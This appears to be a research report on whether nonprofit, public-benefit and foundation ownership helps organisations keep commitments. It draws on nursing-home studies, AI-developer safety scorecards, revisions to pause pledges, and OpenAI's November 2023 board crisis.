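Nonprofit nursing homes had more or better staff and fewer pressure ulcers (bedsores) than for-profit homes. The other two results also favoured nonprofits but could be due to chance. One of them, the number of deficiencies, is the closest of the four to a measure of keeping commitments, because inspectors were checking whether homes met their obligations.

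The differences are modest, and detecting them takes a lot of data. If 8% of residents in for-profit homes had pressure ulcers, an odds ratio of 0.91 would mean that about 7.3% of residents in nonprofit homes had them. A simple comparison would need roughly 25,000 residents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

The main weakness of these studies is that for-profit and nonprofit homes may admit different people. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) describes two American studies that tried to get around this. They compared people newly admitted to almost 14,000 homes by how much closer they lived to a nonprofit home than to a for-profit one. People tend to choose a home nearby, so distance affects which type they enter but should have little to do with how ill they are. Both studies found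 more hospital admissions among residents of for-profit homes, and one also found worse mobility, pain and everyday functioning.

This method accounts for differences between residents but not between owners. Religious and community groups run many nonprofit homes, and they might provide the same care if the homes were for-profit. The selection effect therefore remains, even in a sample of 14,000 homes.

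Results from other countries are mixed. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official audits of all 10,168 German homes. For-profit homes had lower quality in five of six categories, but they also charged about 10% less, so their lower prices may explain part of the gap. In Sweden, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between nonprofit and for-profit homes in resources such as staffing or in how they delivered care.

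*Workplace Integrated Safety and Health Program Uptake in Nursing Homes* surveyed 543 directors of nursing in three American states about how fully their homes had adopted a set of practices for protecting workers, and found no meaningful link between adoption and ownership. The directors were rating their own workplaces, which may have hidden real differences. Still, the result suggests that an organisation's legal form could affect how much it spends on staff without affecting which safety procedures it adopts.

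Conduct also varies among homes with the same legal form. Ronald and colleagues report a study that divided 952 for-profit homes in California into four groups by profit. Inspectors found significantly more serious deficiencies in the most profitable group than in any of the other three. For-profit homes also generally do better in regions where public or nonprofit providers dominate, while some nonprofits in mostly for-profit markets start chasing revenue at the expense of quality. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete in a mostly for-profit market, since most of their large rivals are ordinary companies.

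### Conversions from nonprofit to for-profit

Following the same organisation through a change of legal form removes some of the differences between owners that confound the other studies. Ronald and colleagues cite research from the United States and Sweden in which some measures of quality fell after nursing homes converted to for-profit ownership. Homes that converted to nonprofit ownership generally improved, but they began improving before the conversion, so the new legal form cannot have caused the earlier improvement. Perhaps nonprofit buyers prefer homes that are already getting better.

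A conversion can also bring in new owners, managers and debts, so a decline afterwards may have little to do with the legal form. The nursing-home results show why we should look at the trend before a conversion, not just compare the year before with the year after.

The history of American hospices suggests that a change of investors can affect how a business behaves even if it has always been for-profit. According to *A Strategic Path Forward for Hospice and Palliative Care*, most early for-profit hospices were family businesses with a reputation for excellent care. Many of the families later sold shares to the public, and private equity firms then bought other hospices, mostly nonprofits. Concerns about quality grew over the same period, but the paper describes the causes as complicated. It describes a trend and does not compare similar hospices under different owners, so it is weaker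 evidence than the nursing-home studies.

### Public benefit corporations

Research on PBCs covers their investors and paperwork much more than their conduct. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, counted the 707 investments that Weiss cites, which went to 295 Delaware PBCs and came mostly from conventional profit-seeking funds. The median funding round was $2 million for a PBC and $2.9 million for other companies with the same investors. The gap was much wider in late-stage venture rounds, at $5 million against $21 million. Large investors may have been wary of the form, or PBCs may have been in businesses that needed less money. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised far more than any company in the sample, so PBC status does not prevent a company from raising large sums.

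Dorff and colleagues say their data cannot show whether PBCs pursue their stated purposes or use them as marketing. They do cite one finding about conduct. In 2015 the law professor J. Haskell Murray looked for the social performance reports that benefit corporations must produce by law, and found them for only 8% of the companies in the sample. None of the four state laws involved set a specific penalty for failing to produce a report or required companies to file it with the state.

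This is the most direct evidence we have on whether companies with a public purpose in their charters meet a simple public reporting obligation, and most didn't. But the laws were new, and many of the companies were probably small businesses with nobody assigned to write the report. Ordinary companies had no duty to report, so there is no comparison group. AI developers also get far more attention from journalists and researchers, who would notice a missing report.

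Outside certification may lead benefit corporations to report more extensively. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation* (2023) describes a computer-aided analysis, by a researcher named Lucas, of benefit corporations' reports. Companies certified by the nonprofit B Lab wrote the most extensive reports, followed by uncertified companies that mentioned B Lab, then the rest. Companies that seek certification may already be keener to report, and a long report isn't necessarily an honest one. But all the companies had the same legal status, so that status can't explain the differences.

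Companies can also write stronger commitments into their charters than the PBC statute requires. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) summarises a study of all 19 PBCs that had traded on a stock exchange by the end of 2023, excluding those that listed by merging with a shell company. The study matched each one with 20 ordinary corporations. According to the abstract, some PBC charters had several provisions reinforcing the company's purpose, some had none, and most fell in between. PBCs whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to include such provisions.

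The study compares the text of charters and does not test whether companies with stronger charters behave better. It shows that PBCs can have very different legal commitments, which is a reason to judge OpenAI and Anthropic by their own documents. None of this work compares the conduct of PBCs with that of similar ordinary companies, so the prediction that PBCs keep their commitments better is untested outside AI too.

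### Companies owned by foundations

In a foundation-owned company, such as the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk or the brewer Carlsberg, a charity or similar body holds a controlling stake. The foundation often holds a minority of the shares but a majority of the votes, an arrangement similar to OpenAI's.

Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, compared Danish foundation-owned companies with companies under other kinds of ownership. The foundations were more stable owners, and their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour. These traits could help a company keep an expensive promise through a bad year, though keeping managers for longer could also protect a careless chief executive. The index does not measure product safety or broken promises.

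*How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, a broader study from IE University, reports that foundation-owned companies in 28 countries had environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points above those of conventional companies. ESG scores come closer to measuring social conduct, but they combine many topics and depend partly on what companies disclose, so good reporting can raise them. Founders who give a company to a foundation may also have run it responsibly beforehand.

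Foundations vary in how they use their power. Hwang and Lund mention the Pierre Fabre Foundation, which owns most of a French consumer-goods company but says it takes no direct part in management. In 2002 the trust that controls the American chocolate maker Hershey negotiated a $12.5 billion sale of its stake to protect the finances of the school it supports. Local people were outraged, because about 6,200 of them worked for the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, a judge temporarily blocked the sale, and the trust abandoned it.

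The trust could plausibly argue that selling served its charitable purpose, even though the sale might have hurt the town. A charity's control therefore protects the public only against harms that its purpose covers. The dispute also concerned a sale of assets, which an attorney general can police more easily than a safety decision.

### How far the evidence applies to AI

Outsiders struggle to verify safety promises, especially those about protecting model weights, just as families struggle to judge a nursing home. But safety promises often protect people who are not customers. Someone who dies in an engineered pandemic may never have used the model that helped cause it, while a paying customer may prefer a model with fewer restrictions. Customers therefore have less reason to reward a trustworthy developer than families have to reward a trustworthy nursing home.

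Charitable giving may be a closer match. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (Ellman, 1982) argues that contract failure explains donor-funded organisations much better than those that serve customers. A donor to famine relief pays for food that someone else will eat, and cannot easily check that it arrives. The public is in a similar position to the people who need the food, but investors who want a return now provide most of the money for AI development.

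OpenAI Group and Anthropic also lack the ban on distributing profit, because PBCs can pay profits to shareholders. The nursing-home evidence therefore applies best to OpenAI before 2019, when it was simply a charity. Today's OpenAI looks more like a Danish foundation-owned company. However, the Danish companies borrow cautiously, while AI developers need enormous amounts of outside money. That need gives investors and suppliers the kind of leverage that Weiss describes.

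Results are also harder to measure for AI developers than for nursing homes. Inspectors visit nursing homes, and pressure ulcers are common enough to count, but the worst harms that AI safety frameworks address are rare. Suppose a careless developer had a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careful one had a 1% chance. The careless developer would have an 82% chance of avoiding a disaster for ten years, compared with 90% for the careful one, so we could infer very little from a clean record about how careful a developer had been.

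A better approach is to look at what developers put into safety, such as staff, computing power and time for testing before a release. Nonprofit nursing homes had their clearest advantage in staffing, which researchers can measure without waiting for anyone to be hurt. However, developers don't publish these figures in a standard form, and with six companies, researchers couldn't distinguish a gap of around 10%, like the one in nursing homes, from chance.

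## Scorecards that rank AI developers

Researchers have also compared AI developers by scoring them on the same list of safety practices. OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places in three detailed scorecards from 2025 and 2026, as we would expect if mission-bound structures worked. However, none of the scorecards measures whether companies keep their commitments, and two of them give companies credit for the structures themselves.

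### What each scorecard measures

Wang and colleagues' scorecard on the White House commitments measures the conduct that companies disclose. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. A company earned a point if its public documents showed that it did what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses didn't count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. The mean was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

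Some points were much easier to earn than others. Eight of the 16 companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average was 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its full results, because Palantir gets zero in the first and full marks in the second. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for weight security.

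*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores what companies promise in writing. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, checked twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. The four areas count equally. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%.

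These scores rate what each framework says, whether or not the developer follows it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers report test results, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing such results. That lapse does not affect xAI's score. Similarly, a company with careful internal practices but a short framework would score badly.

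The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct, promises and disclosure together. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. The evidence included safety test results, framework texts, whistleblowing policies and executives' public statements. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them graded every domain. The Institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, all in the C range. Meta got a D+ with 1.32, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI got an F with 0.65, and DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France also got Fs.

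The next table shows the average score by each company's legal form at the time, with the number of companies in brackets. Inflection AI has its own row because it was a PBC with neither a controlling charity nor a trust. xAI counts as unlisted because its owner, SpaceX, didn't list until June 2026.

| Legal form | White House commitments | Safety frameworks | Safety index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 82% (2) | 34% (2) | 2.47 (2) |
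| PBC with no charity or trust | 37% (1) | none | none |
| Listed companies and their units | 53% (10) | 17% (6) | 1.27 (4) |
| Unlisted ordinary companies | 40% (3) | 15% (4) | 0.48 (3) |

OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of every other group. Inflection's low score fits the legal analysis, which gave little reason to expect PBC status alone to change conduct. But Inflection is only one company, and it may have had few people left to write safety documents after Microsoft hired most of its staff earlier in 2024.

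Listed companies did better than unlisted ordinary companies in all three scorecards. We would expect the opposite if belonging to a large commercial group made a developer less careful. But the result could reflect the listed companies' larger staffs more than their conduct.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic gained their lead

The averages for ordinary companies include firms such as Adobe and Apple, which have little in common with OpenAI. A fairer comparison is with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which averaged 71% on the White House commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic were 11 percentage points ahead of them, or about three indicators out of 30.

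Most of that gap comes from two indicators that only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied. Both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for risk assessments, and had red-teamed their models for every type of risk that the commitments list. Without these two indicators, Google would tie with OpenAI at 23 points out of 28, and Microsoft would tie with Anthropic at 22.

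These are significant practices. Letting a government body test a model exposes the developer to unwelcome findings, so the agreements are better evidence of care than another published policy. But they give very little support to a claim about corporate structure, because an ordinary company's board could have approved the same agreement, and nothing in the scorecard links either practice to a decision by OpenAI's charity or Anthropic's trust. On another indicator, whether a company gives its trust and safety team real authority or resources, Google and Inflection earned the point and OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

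The index shows a similarly uneven lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the same grades in three of the six domains:

- a C+ for risk assessment, which covers the tests companies have actually run on their models
- a C for current harms, which covers safety test results, privacy, and incidents involving their products
- a B- for sharing information

OpenAI scored one grade step higher than Google DeepMind, a unit of Google, on safety frameworks, plans for extreme risks, and governance, but no higher in the two domains closest to actual conduct. Anthropic scored higher than Google DeepMind in five domains and tied with it on risk assessment.

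Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points in the index, while OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27. The differences between the two mission-bound companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, therefore affect the grades at least as much as the differences between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Scores vary even more among the ordinary companies, from 2.01 for Google DeepMind to 0.33 for Mistral.

### Giving credit for structure

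One indicator in the index, "Company Structure & Mandate", assesses whether a company's legal form includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. The Future of Life Institute says it included the indicator because features such as public benefit corporation (PBC) status create "legally binding constraints that can override short-term financial pressures". Reviewers could read detailed descriptions of Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's controlling charity, but Google DeepMind's entry described it only as a for-profit company that is part of Google.

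This makes the index circular as a test of structure. If a company gets a better grade for having a trust, that grade can't be evidence that trusts improve conduct. The assumption behind the indicator is also doubtful, because Delaware law binds a PBC's directors only weakly.

We can partly correct for this by removing the governance domain, which contains the structure indicator and three indicators on whistleblowing. The overall score is the plain average of six domain scores, so we multiply it by six, subtract the governance score and divide by five. The Institute publishes only letter grades for each domain. It appears to round down, because the results table lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C, and a C+ starts at 2.3. Anthropic's B for governance therefore means a score between 3.0 and 3.3. Its six domain scores add up to 15.96, so the other five total between 12.66 and 12.96, an average of 2.53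 to 2.59.

| Company | Published score | Governance grade | Score without governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 2.53–2.59 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.28–2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | 2.01–2.07 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.24–1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 0.92–1.06 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.84–0.90 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.64–0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.42–0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.26–0.40 |

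The order stays the same, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 to about 0.25. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind hardly changes. Circular scoring therefore made Anthropic's margin look larger but didn't put it in first place.

Some circularity remains, because the domain on safety frameworks has its own indicator for independent oversight. If we remove that domain as well, the top three stay in the same order. Every reviewer also received the material on company structure, so someone impressed by Anthropic's trust might have read the rest of the company's evidence more generously. Recalculating the scores can't remove that effect.

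A company's legal form may have little to do with its internal rules, judging by the whistleblowing indicators. The Institute rated whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously and are protected from retaliation. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Google had not published its policy but described it in the Institute's survey, so a reviewer who valued openness could reasonably have graded it lower than its average suggests.

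SaferAI's scorecard is also partly circular, because it gives credit for corporate structure itself. It gives Anthropic 75% on one criterion because the Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees the company from outside the board, and OpenAI 90% on another because of its board's Safety and Security Committee. Naver, an ordinary listed company in South Korea, also got 90% for its board's role in risk decisions, so a company doesn't need a mission-bound structure to earn those marks. Without the governance criteria, OpenAI would score 33%, Anthropic 29%, and Meta and Google DeepMind 23% each. The two mission-bound companies would still lead but would swap places. The White House scorecard avoids this problem because it has no indicator for legal form.

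### How easily chance could produce these rankings

A permutation test measures how often a pattern would appear if we assigned labels at random. In the index of nine companies, the two labeled "mission-bound" ranked first and second. There are 36 possible pairs of companies, and only one consists of the top two, so random labeling would produce this result about 3% of the time.

That probability depends on which companies we include. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to compare Chinese and American developers fairly. It says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to follow voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, or draft laws and government standards, which are common in China. If we leave out the three Chinese companies, the remaining six form 15 possible pairs, and the probability rises to about 7% with every grade unchanged.

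The comparison between mission-bound companies and others also depends on how we classify companies such as xAI, which gave up its benefit corporation status in 2024. There is a good argument for still counting it as mission-bound. If careless companies tend to abandon benefit status, counting only those that keep it would make the status look more effective than it is. The argument against is that a legal form can hardly influence a company that no longer has it.

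Among the six non-Chinese companies, xAI came fifth. If it counts as mission-bound, the three mission-bound companies ranked first, second and fifth, for a total of 8. Of the 20 possible groups of three, four have ranks that total 8 or less, so three companies picked at random would do at least this well 20% of the time.

The table repeats both calculations for all three scorecards. xAI never signed the White House commitments, so the third company for that scorecard is Inflection. Companies with equal scores each get the average of their ranks.

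| Ranking | Companies | Chance that a random pair comes first and second | Third company added | Chance that a random trio does as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | 16 | 1 in 120 (0.8%) | Inflection | 80 in 560 (14%) |
| Safety frameworks | 12 | 1 in 66 (1.5%) | xAI | 19 in 220 (9%) |
| Safety index | 9 | 1 in 36 (3%) | xAI | 11 in 84 (13%) |
| Safety index without Chinese companies | 6 | 1 in 15 (7%) | xAI | 4 in 20 (20%) |

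The pattern is fragile, because moving a single company from one group to the other is enough to raise every probability in the table above 5%. We shouldn't treat these figures as findings, even where the probability is below 5%. A permutation test is most useful when researchers decide which groups to compare before they see the results, and the rankings were already public when these groups were chosen.

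We also can't multiply the probabilities together to get an extremely small one, because the scorecards rate many of the same companies on many of the same documents. The Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its domain on safety frameworks. If a reviewer at SaferAI misread OpenAI's framework, the mistake could affect both rankings.

Most importantly, we could only conclude from a low probability that OpenAI and Anthropic probably have something in common that raises their scores, not what it is. They are also the only two of the nine companies with headquarters in San Francisco, so a test of whether being based in San Francisco makes AI developers safer would give the same result of 1 in 36.

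### Other explanations for high scores

The selection effect is the most obvious alternative explanation. Founders who worry enough about an AI catastrophe to set up a charity or a trust are also more likely to hire safety researchers, write detailed frameworks and talk about extreme risks in public. Talking about these risks directly raises a company's score, because one of the index's indicators is whether the company's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks.

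Google DeepMind is a rough test of whether a leader's beliefs matter, because it is an ordinary corporate unit whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he would support a pause in AI development. It came third, closer to OpenAI than to Meta, which fits the idea that beliefs matter. But reviewers also found a gap between what Hassabis tells the public and how Google behaves when governments propose safety laws. A worried leader may be able to fund good research inside a large company without controlling its political activity.

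xAI is a harder case for anyone who thinks beliefs explain everything. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years and personally supported a Californian safety bill, but xAI got an F. Reviewers described a gap between Musk's statements and the company's actions. Public concern about AI is cheap to express, so we can't use it as a reliable measure of how much a founder will give up for safety.

Whether a company cooperates with the graders also affects its rank. Five of the nine companies answered the Institute's survey, and they took the top five places. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 126, so answering the survey is more closely associated with a high rank than mission-bound structure is. Companies that don't respond lose credit on an indicator for participation and give reviewers less evidence. xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition, and fell from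 fourth place to seventh. Its conduct may also have worsened, but the ranking alone isn't enough to separate the two causes.

Product strategy may also explain the differences in scores. Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba release the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. They then can't monitor what users do with those models or stop them from removing the safeguards, and the index includes an indicator for protecting safeguards against such changes. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objects that its customers can build the safety controls they need, and that open models allow independent scrutiny. None of the four companies has a mission-bound structure, so we can't use the index to separate the effect of legal form from that of releasing weights.

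The reviewers' views may have influenced the grades too. Axios points out that the Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several members of the panel share its concerns. A panel more worried about discrimination or the concentration of power might have ranked the same companies differently. The choice of criteria also affects the rankings. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, which leaves out published research and model cards.

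In the White House scorecard, membership of the Frontier Model Forum separates high scorers from low scorers more sharply than legal form does. According to Wang and colleagues, its six members averaged 74% and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing may have changed very little, and a high score would reflect what a company was already doing.

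Finally, companies differ in how many promises they make, so a company can rank high on one measure and low on another. If one developer kept 16 of its 20 safety promises and another kept all four of its own, the first would do much better in a scorecard of written frameworks, and its users might be safer. But its adherence rate would be 80%, compared with 100% for the second. OpenAI and Anthropic have the most demanding frameworks by SaferAI's measure, so they also have the most promises they could break. A fair test would compare how several companies handled a similar promise.

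### The companies that weakened their pledges to pause

According to the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to specified danger thresholds. Anthropic now says that whether it considers a pause will depend partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to competitors' releases. Reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated from its own.

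Although these changes are revisions rather than breaches, they are some of the strongest evidence in the scorecards against the view that structure protects safety commitments. A promise to pause could be very expensive to keep, so if that view were right, mission-bound companies should be more likely than ordinary ones to stand by it. Yet a company under a charity, a company with a trust, a unit of Google and a company controlled by its founder all revised their promises in the same direction.

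The rankings largely hide when a company weakens its pledges. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel still gave Anthropic its highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-. Reviewers considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed, even after the change. A company can therefore lead a ranking of written promises soon after withdrawing one of its most important ones. xAI is not on the list of companies that weakened their pledges, but its framework had no conditions for halting development, so it had much less to withdraw.

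Competition is the simplest explanation for a change that companies with such different structures all made. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already judged risk by comparison with rivals under their frameworks. For example, Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a dangerous act, so Meta's model could stop meeting the threshold if another company had a similar one. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little to the total risk. Under such rules, one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone else without any of them breaking a promise.

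A board that cared only about the public might also drop a promise to pause alone if it expected careless rivals to take its customers, so the revisions don't prove that OpenAI or Anthropic put profit first. But both companies already had rivals when they made their pledges, and the pledges were valuable because they didn't depend on what those rivals did.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, is harsher, saying in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The frameworks don't go that far, since they still require safeguards for dangerous models. Anthropic's framework also requires the company's board and trust to explicitly approve a decision to proceed when a comparison with competitors plays a major role in it. The trust therefore has a role in the decisions where competitive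 pressure is likely to be strongest, although it could still approve them.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. Their proposals would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Hassabis's support for a pause came with similar conditions. The Future of Life Institute complains that the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Until the companies settle those points, nobody can tell whether one of them has broken its commitment.

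The companies did differ in how openly they revised their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic published extensive reasoning when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally, while Google DeepMind and xAI loosened other parts of their frameworks without a clear justification. Anthropic therefore did better than the two ordinary companies at keeping the Seoul promise to explain such changes, even though it gave up a more demanding promise.

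## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the board of the charity that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board. The charity then had almost complete legal power over the company, so the episode is the most direct test so far of whether nonprofit control works when managers and investors resist it.

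### The board's powers

The charity's board governed all of OpenAI, including its for-profit business. Investors had bought a claim on the profits, up to a cap, but couldn't vote on who sat on the board. Microsoft, which invested $10 billion that year, had no seat. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital investors in a typical startup take board seats, which give them a say in hiring and firing senior managers. OpenAI's investors had no such say over Altman.

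Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; the president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2023) noted in announcing the dismissal that its independent directors held no equity in the company. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote against themselves, so removing Altman required the votes of all four other directors, since losing one would have split the board three to three.

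Even this narrow majority was new. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He had thought it impossible until several directors left for unrelated reasons and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The charity had the same legal powers throughout that year, but too few directors were willing to use them.

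### From dismissal to reinstatement

*Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that the four directors had discussed Altman in secret for weeks. Sutskever sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo, using a disappearing email because he feared a leak. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever kept it from Altman because he expected him to "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

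On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. It appointed the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, though it wanted him to stay on as president. Brockman resigned the same day.

By Saturday, pressure from investors and employees had led the board to want both men back, according to press reports that Fan and Nguyen cite. That weekend the directors also spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that Toner seemed the keenest. Toner disputes this, and the Marketing AI Institute quotes her denying that she arranged the call or that the other directors supported a merger. The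 talks ended almost immediately.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. More than 700 of about 770 staff later signed, according to Ifeng Tech's *OpenAI's former CTO recalls Altman's dismissal* (2026). Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

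Employees also had money to lose. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy some of their stakes in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms if the company collapsed.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became chair, and former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers also joined the board. Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer, according to a message from Altman to staff that OpenAI published.

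The departing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at first, and OpenAI agreed to an independent review of what had happened. According to Farrow in the interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, the directors had demanded this review as a condition of leaving.

### Was safety the reason?

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents, and finished in March 2024. According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the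 board that month.

If this is right, the crisis provides little evidence about safety commitments, because a board might fall out with its chief executive over honesty at any company. But the summary isn't conclusive. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had both joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and the employees' letter had asked for Taylor by name. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but outsiders can't check their conclusions because OpenAI released only a few paragraphs. Farrow contrasts this with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced published reports of hundreds of pages.

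WilmerHale's finding rules out a dispute over whether a particular product was dangerous. The directors could still have stopped trusting what Altman told them about safety, and some of them later said they had.

In an interview published in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, this made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked. She also said that the board learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that Altman hadn't told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, even though he presented himself as having no financial interest in the company.

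Shivon Zilis, another former director, supports the account of ChatGPT's release. She testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of notice, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Zilis is close to Musk, and his lawyers represented her, but Toner, who gave the same account, has no obvious reason to help him. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research preview and didn't foresee its popularity, so its failure to tell the board may have been careless rather than deliberate. Either way, the directors couldn't have delayed a release they didn't know about.

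The allegation about safety reviews is more serious, but the evidence for it is weaker. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that assessed models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the board, and that this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Sutskever's memo contained the same allegation about a model called GPT-4 Turbo, but he got the story and the screenshots from Murati, so the two accounts aren't independent. He never asked the lawyer concerned, and he testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the board or whether Altman had opposed a review.

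In a separate incident, GPT-4 went into use in India before the safety board had reviewed it. *TechCrunch*'s trial report, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, describes this as one of the warning signs that led to the dismissal. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues report in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* that employees were also arguing about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, and that they raised the subject with Sutskever at a staff meeting after the dismissal. This doesn't show that the directors dismissed Altman because of the staff's disagreement.

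Altman rejects the accusations of dishonesty. He told the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Musk lost the case, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports, but the jury was deciding his claims against OpenAI, not whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

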